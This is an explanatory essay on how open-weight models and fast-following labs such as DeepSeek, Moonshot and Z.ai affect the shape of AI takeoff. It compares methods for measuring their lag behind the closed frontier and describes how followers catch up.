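# How open-weight models and fast-following labs affect the shape of AI takeoff

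## What do takeoff, open weights and fast followers mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest systems today. Other developers, many of them Chinese, reproduce much of what those systems can do within months, and often release their models for anyone to download. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are the best known of these. It is hard to say whether such followers change the course of a takeoff, partly because writers on the subject use "takeoff", "open" and "behind" in more than one sense.

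The frontier is the most capable AI at a given date. The public frontier includes only released models, while the private frontier also includes models that laboratories have not released. Both depend on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models and to run research experiments.

### The speed of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI far above that level. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months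 or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have since shifted. In Ajeya Cotra's Planned Obsolescence essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, people with the "fast" view expect vastly superhuman AI within months of AI fully automating AI research, while people with the "slow" view expect the world to be transformed within years. Bostrom would have called both moderate. In current writing, "slow takeoff" usually means one that lasts a few years, and it doesn't imply that AGI is far away.

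*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures takeoff from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The paper defines full speed as a laboratory putting half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. The length of a takeoff therefore depends partly on how developers choose to use their compute.

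Most fast scenarios rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the end state, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In that looser sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun across the industry. The two statements are compatible because research can be automated to different degrees.

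In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging takeoff speed by economic growth rather than elapsed time. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. A slow takeoff therefore includes some years of unprecedented growth before growth becomes explosive.

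*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple case to examine how much warning a slow takeoff would give. In this case, AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output. With human output held at 1, the figures for the years around that doubling are as follows.

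| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Between year 0 and year 4 total output almost doubles, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet growth in year 2 is no higher than some countries have managed without AI, and by year 5 output is doubling annually. Annual tripling of AI output is roughly the dividing line. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would not count as slow.

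Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, rejected world output as a measure of takeoff speed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expected output to stay on trend "up until the world ends abruptly", because regulation and slow adoption would hold back the economic effects of weaker AI until a system arrived that could get round them. Even if his forecast is wrong, output depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, so Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of capability gain and the speed of economic transformation as separate points of dispute. Capability is more useful for comparing leaders with followers, since a follower's models can catch up long before any effect appears in the national accounts.

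### Smooth over time, even across actors

A takeoff can be fast without any jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "continuous, but fast" for growth along a single steep curve and "discontinuous" for a sudden step in capability or in its rate of change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, assumes that progress is approximately continuous relative to the compute, research effort and data that go into it. It doesn't assume the same for calendar time. If AI systems take over machine learning research, research effort may rise sharply, and progress that is smooth relative to effort can then look like a sudden jump over calendar time.

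All of that concerns the best system at each date. Continuity across actors instead describes how small the capability differences between developers are at a given moment. Progress can be continuous over time but not across actors. Suppose a laboratory called Alder improves its best model by one point a week on some agreed scale, and its only rival, Birch, improves at the same rate but started eighteen months later. Birch is always 78 points behind. If 78 points is the difference between a competent programmer and a system that can run a whole research institute, Alder has something that no one else has. Progress can also be continuous across actors but not over time. Suppose Alder makes no progress for a year, then finds an idea that adds 50 points overnight and posts both the idea and the model online the next morning. The best system has improved suddenly, but Birch catches up by the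 weekend.

Both kinds of continuity, however, depend on Christiano's premise that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would come first, but not that its impact would be similar. He argued that it might embody 19 of the 20 critical insights without having anything like 95 percent of the effect, much as chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have built no spaceships. They were arguing about successive systems, but a follower's model is also a slightly worse AI, one that exists alongside the leader's. If Christiano is right, a small gap is only a small disadvantage for the follower, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, a follower could trail narrowly on every test and still lack the one capability that matters.

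### Open weights, open source and API access

A trained language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and the DeepSeek models as examples. A model is open source only if its developer also releases the training data and code, as the research institute Ai2 does with OLMo. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two categories, because the chipmaker releases much, but not all, of their training data. Claude and GPT, by contrast, are available only through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model while the company keeps control of it.

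According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), people who have only a model's weights cannot reproduce it from scratch, because they lack the training data and code. Releasing the weights therefore shares the model's capabilities but leaves out much of the method for building it. People with the weights can still fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and can remove its safeguards at little cost. A company that sells API access can cut off a user or withdraw a model altogether, but it can do neither once it has published the weights.

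In principle, licences restore some control. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot requires a separate agreement from businesses above a $20 million threshold that sell access to its Kimi K3. Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms constrain anyone determined to ignore them, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

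Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a developer can do through an API without access to the stronger model's weights. A fast follower is a developer that reproduces frontier capability within months, usually at lower cost, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was also open-weight, but both leaders and fast followers can choose whether to publish their weights.

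### Lag and gap

"How far behind?" has an answer in time and an answer in capability. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on the same date. Write F(t) for the capability of the frontier at time t, and suppose the follower always has what the frontier had a time L earlier, so that its capability is F(t − L). Then

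gap = F(t) − F(t − L) ≈ L × F′(t),

where F′(t) is the frontier's rate of improvement. The relation is exact when that rate is constant, and close as long as the rate changes little within the span of the lag. A follower half a year behind a frontier that gains 10 points a year trails by 5 points. If the frontier speeds up to 20 points a year and the lag stays at half a year, it trails by 10, though the follower has become no slower at catching up.

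Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. If a follower's lag stayed constant through that change, its gap in score would have nearly doubled. For measures that grow by repeated doubling, the gap is better expressed as a ratio, 2^(L/d), where L is the lag and d is the doubling time. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. With an eight-month lag, the leader's models could handle tasks 2.2 times as long as the follower's on the old trend and four times as long on the new one.

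In practice, the lag can change. It depends on the follower's research and compute, and on its catch-up rate, the share of the capability gap that it closes per year by learning from the leader. It also depends on whether one measures from the public frontier or the private one, which includes unreleased models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that matches the model six months after release is nine months behind the private frontier.

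A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Whether a lead of a given length is enough depends on the speed of takeoff. Cotra prefers to measure that speed by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in each calendar year once AI has automated the intellectual work of science. If the world makes two years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead equals one year of technology, and if it makes 400, the same lead equals 200 years. Cotra thinks a centuries-long lead in weapons technology would probably be decisive.

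### Why one answer does not settle the rest

The effect of followers on takeoff depends on how far they trail the leader, how evenly capability spreads across all actors, how fast the frontier moves overall, and how free a leader is to slow down. Bostrom (2016) distinguished several of these factors in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, before the current generation of language models existed. He thought it fairly clear that opening up existing research spreads current techniques faster. He found it much less clear whether openness also speeds up new research, since sharing results reduces duplicated effort, but a firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to fund more of them. He also warned that openness could make the race so close around the arrival of advanced AI that no developer could win it while using a safety method that takes extra time.

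The answers can differ in other ways too. If one follower is three months behind the leader and everyone else is years behind them both, the gap between the top two is small but capability is spread very unevenly. Freely available weights might spread capability widely but drain the revenue that pays for the next frontier model, making progress slower. Pressure from followers might also make the leader improve twice as fast, which would double the gap in capability if the lag in months stayed the same.

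Freedom to slow down is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that this does not mean halting training, and has since proposed pacing as a principle for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). How far a leader can slow down depends more on the follower's lag in months than on the gap in points, and even more on what the follower would do once the leader slowed down. A follower that learns mainly by imitation would slow down too, because it would have nothing new to imitate, whereas one with its own strong research programme would catch up and keep advancing.

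## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put open-weight models about two to ten months behind the frontier. Nearly all of these estimates use the same method. An evaluator takes an open-weight model's score, finds when a closed model (one available only through its developer) first scored at least as high, and counts the time from that date to the open-weight model's release. For example, DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached on 12 September 2024, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

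The procedure needs a scale that can hold models released years apart. A single test rarely serves for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. Evaluators therefore pool many tests, usually with a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version. Each model i has an unknown ability θᵢ, each task j has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

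p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. Because the fit accounts for task difficulty, two models can be placed on the same scale even if they didn't take exactly the same tests. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores about 126.

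### Averages and single releases

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the measurement for Epoch in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and found that the gap since January had averaged four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

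The two figures in points are hard to compare because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October data but less than 3 points below it in the May data, though neither model had changed. Lags in months are more reliable because they depend on which model reached a level first, not on the size of a point. They are still affected by the uncertainty in each score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in May, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

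*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured individual releases instead of an average. It used scores from the Progress Index, which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in October to track capability over time on one continuous scale (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
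| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These releases span July 2024 to December 2026, and the lags show no clear trend. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, although its weights had been out for only 29 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

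Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get worse in those 29 days; the lag of the best open model grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point. If no open model had improved on Kimi K3 between its release in late July and 4 November, its lag would have grown from 95 days to about 195 before Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64. Evaluators who report only release-day lags make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on a typical day.

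The measured lag depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights, so the lag is 52 days by the API date and 64 days by the weights date. The weights date is the right one for measuring how capability spreads to the public. The API date is better for comparing competing laboratories, though even that comes some time after the developer first had a working model.

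### Three ways to count one catch-up

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, gives longer lags than Epoch or Raschka, partly because of how it measures them. It uses 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and about 110 data points. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold every 5 percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open model does.

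Suppose that the best open score on a benchmark jumps from 20 to 40 percent, and that closed models passed 25 percent ten months ago and 40 percent four months ago. Raschka's rule would record a lag of four months, because it uses only the new model's final score. The threshold rule also records the older gaps that the new model has just closed, the longest of which is ten months. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one test, the reply was that the model itself was closer, but that a gap of about ten months had existed and had to be counted. The threshold rule measures how long only closed models can reach a given score, not the age of the closed model that the newest open one resembles.

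*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a third method. It divides the history of language models into three eras, chooses a set of benchmarks for each, and measures how long open models took to match the combined score of the era's first leading closed model. By this measure, the original DeepSeek-R1 fell 12.1 points short of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after the release of o1-preview. The other two methods both give 4.3 months for the same catch-up.

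These rules also lead to opposite accounts of the trend. Cloutier and colleagues found that the catch-up time roughly halved with each era. In the latest era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass that model. The LessWrong study found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. Both findings could be true, because open models can reach the first milestone of an era faster than before and still be further behind the newest model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, so they had time for nearly three more releases before Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

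The claim of halving is the weaker of the two because it rests on three eras whose boundaries, models and tests the analysts picked by hand. The LessWrong trend appears separately in public and private benchmarks, which share no data. But developers reported much of its early data themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which data points to keep, though people sometimes overruled it. Epoch's move from three months to four is a small change in the same direction as the LessWrong trend.

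### Public tests and private tests

The choice of test affects the measured lag at least as much as the counting rule does. The LessWrong study put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers of open models train on material close to the public tests, or fail to filter the tests themselves out of their training data, so the models' scores rise faster than their abilities.

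CAISI found the same pattern when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the nine benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

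The scores on separate tests show where that difference came from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
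| Porting software between languages (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

All three models score close to full marks in mathematics and science, which leaves little room for a gap. They differ widely on the puzzles, the porting task and the hacking challenges. The hacking challenges are public, so secrecy can't fully explain the differences. These challenges are also harder than the science questions and require a model to work through many steps with tools. An average that includes many easy tests will make followers look closer to the frontier than an average of mostly hard ones.

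CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a somewhat shorter lag. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its tests within days of a major release, giving an unusually clear example of how the measured gap depends on the tests used. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of scores on current tasks, and it revises the index as old tests become too easy. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model scored 55 on the index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with 60 percent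 of the weight on private test sets or withheld answers and more weight on long practical tasks. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 with no change in either model.

Moonshot had not yet published the weights at that point. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gave the best score among models with public weights as 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. By early December, the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro had widened again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an essay by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked twelfth. Kimi K3.1 Pro had gained a point, so the gap widened only because the new leader scored higher. The essay suggests that this may be because leading laboratories use AI in their own research.

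A model can be 18 points and 93 days behind the frontier in the same week, because frontier scores can rise that much in three months when progress is fast. The point gap also depends on which tasks the index contains, so comparing the October gap with the gap from an earlier version doesn't show a trend. Raschka used the Progress Index for that reason.

Private tests also have faults, several of which exaggerate the lag. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them, which may have raised its models' scores. Testing a closed model on ARC-AGI-2 sends the puzzles through its developer's systems. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. CAISI avoided this last problem by running the open models on its own cloud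 servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

Open models do well on some private tests. Artificial Analysis has a fully private benchmark of office work, AA-Briefcase, in which models produce documents such as spreadsheets from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 1543 in July, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and 727 points above Kimi K2.6, the model it replaced. The figure of 8 to 10 months averages over tests on which open models are far behind and others on which they are close, so it shouldn't be applied as a correction to every public result.

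No benchmark fully captures ordinary use. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own set of tests, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools around it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that open models handle long inputs less well and need restarting more often during extended tasks. He rejected the view that Chinese developers merely train for benchmarks, and called their models "far closer than many would've expected". But he expects open models to struggle most in specialised fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where good tests still barely exist. If he is right, the lag in real work is longer than most published figures.

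### Old scores and hidden models

All of these measurements show how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. A government planning for the spread of some new ability wants to know how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed one, which nobody can measure yet. The LessWrong study leaves out every threshold that only closed models have crossed, because the lag for those is not yet known. If open models never matched a leading lab's newest achievements, the study would never count them.

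The measurements also count only public models as the frontier. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training.

Claude Mythos Preview is a test case for both problems. Anthropic showed it to selected partners in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Anthropic released nothing comparable to the public until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Cloutier and colleagues treat that release as the end of the wait for Mythos, which they estimate lasted 114 days if training finished in mid-February.

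An open model has probably caught up with Mythos Preview on general ability. No closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have outscored Fable 5. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 came out. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview was, Moonshot took about five months to catch up counting from Fable 5's public release, seven months from when Mythos Preview was shown to partners, and nearly nine months from the assumed end of Mythos Preview's training. The lag is therefore nearly twice as long when measured from the private frontier instead of the public one.

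Mythos Preview stood out for its hacking ability, and the record on that is less clear. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put open models 4 to 7 months behind. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, but it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened on its tests.

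But the institute warned that this did not predict whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In CAISI's figures, Mythos Preview scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 21 on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build the most powerful attack it can on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software. In June, then, open models could do short hacking tasks that closed models had first managed four months earlier, but none had matched Mythos Preview in the two months since it appeared, and it was unclear when one would.

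In July, Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the frontier but did not close it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and reported a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, something only a few closed models had done before.

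Then in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find and exploit security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described the model as close to American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, gave a more cautious estimate in October. It ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in cyber capabilities, at a level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. If those months are counted back from the model's release in August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview. If they are counted back from Epoch's publication in mid-October, closed models reached it between mid-March and mid-April, around the time of the preview.

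Epoch's figure therefore doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, but the model was still clearly dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. An open model can be capable enough to matter for security while it is still some distance behind the leader.

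### What a lag in months means for the length of tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Horizons grow by doubling, so the ratio 2^(L/d) from the previous section converts a lag in months into a difference in task length.

The evaluation group METR reported in March 2025 that horizons were doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for its largely software-based tasks. The ratio between the frontier's horizon and that of a model four months behind has therefore risen from about 1.5 (2^(4/7)) to about 2.2 (2^(4/3.6)).

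| Lag | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 7 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

To hold the ratio at its earlier value of 1.5, a follower would have had to cut its lag from four months to about two. None of the averages above shows a reduction close to that large. The gap has grown even more in hours, because the horizons themselves are longer. In March 2025 the leading models could handle tasks of about an hour, and a follower four months behind would have managed about 40 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and a follower with the same lag would have reached about 12.5 hours.

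The pace of progress differs between fields. The Decoder reported a study by Lyptus Research in which time horizons for offensive hacking had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, or one doubling. The leading models had horizons of roughly three hours, so the open models' horizon would have been about an hour and a half.

The conversion assumes, with little direct evidence, that open models are as far behind in task length as they are on general indexes. A reader of the LessWrong study pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested at the time was Kimi K2, in November 2025. Kimi K2's time horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. If open models are still eight months behind on long tasks, the leading model can now complete tasks nearly five times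 as long as they can.

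## How do followers catch up?

A developer a few months behind the leader does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can use published methods, start from weights others have released, and hire people who have done the work before. It has already seen which results are possible. It also buys its compute later, when the same money buys more. Distillation also helps, but followers would gain on the leader even without it.

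### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Two DeepSeek models from the winter of 2024–25 show several of these advantages together. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word), a component called a router picks a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, so the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek put the weights online and described the design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

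DeepSeek's report explains how its model shares work among its experts clearly enough that an engineer at another company could implement the method from the page that describes it. If the router sends most tokens to the same few experts, training becomes inefficient and can fail. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, they lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. The report also explains how DeepSeek compressed the model's memory of earlier tokens and trained with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory than the usual 16-bit ones.

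The report became famous for the computing time it lists, measured in hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip that American export rules allowed into China until October 2023.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of input it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
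| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers one successful training run at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported number.

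The saving still looked large, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, for comparable or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. The American models that V3 resembled were up to a year old, so he expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he counted as a further factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

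Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $45 million, V3's $5.6 million was an eighth of that and exactly on the trend. If Sonnet cost less, V3 fell short of the trend. Outsiders cannot check this comparison because Amodei, who ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, gave no exact figure for Sonnet. They can make a rougher comparison with the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts GPT-4's training cost at $50–100 million. At a fourfold fall each year, that would have dropped to $4–9 million by the time V3 came out. V3 was the better model, so on this comparison it was slightly ahead of the trend, but not by nearly enough to overturn Amodei's argument.

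Amodei also pointed out that DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that number. Amodei concluded that the company's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. If the report about the chips is right, the low cost of V3's final training run is poor evidence of how much DeepSeek spent to become able to do it.

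DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It added reinforcement learning to a V3-type base model, rewarding the model for reasoning its way to correct answers. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first well-known model of this kind, four months earlier. Amodei thought R1 was "much less interesting" than V3 as engineering, because it essentially replicated o1 and was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. Companies were then spending so little on reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and anyone with a strong base model could join in. He expected this period to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. The short lags measured in 2026 suggest that it lasted longer than he expected, if it has ended at all.

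### What leaders give away

Pretraining accounted for 96 percent of the chip hours in V3's run. Anyone who starts from the published weights can skip that work and use their own compute for later training, which can improve a model a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, gives figures for two pairs of models in which nearly all of the gain came after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses but scored 130 and 140.5.

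A newcomer that builds on downloaded weights can match the best open-weight developer, and perhaps overtake it. But the companies with the strongest base models don't release them, so to reach the closed frontier, the newcomer still has to close the gap in base models or compensate for it later.

A product helps rivals even when its weights and methods are secret, because it proves that the result is possible. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calls this a proof-of-concept effect. The first lab to try an expensive idea may be spending money on a dead end, whereas its followers know that at least one version of the idea works. A published chart can also help followers. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand"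 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Staff who move to another lab take with them much that never appears in a paper, including knowledge of what failed. Anthropic began with former OpenAI employees. Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 there, as Willison notes, and he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more training, while they worked at OpenAI. A company profile by Contrary Research lists Kaplan and Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, among the OpenAI employees who left to found the company in 2021. Anthropic thus started with people who had built the leading models of the day, and five years later it was a leader itself. Both companies are American, though, and the example doesn't show how much knowledge reaches Chinese developers through hiring.

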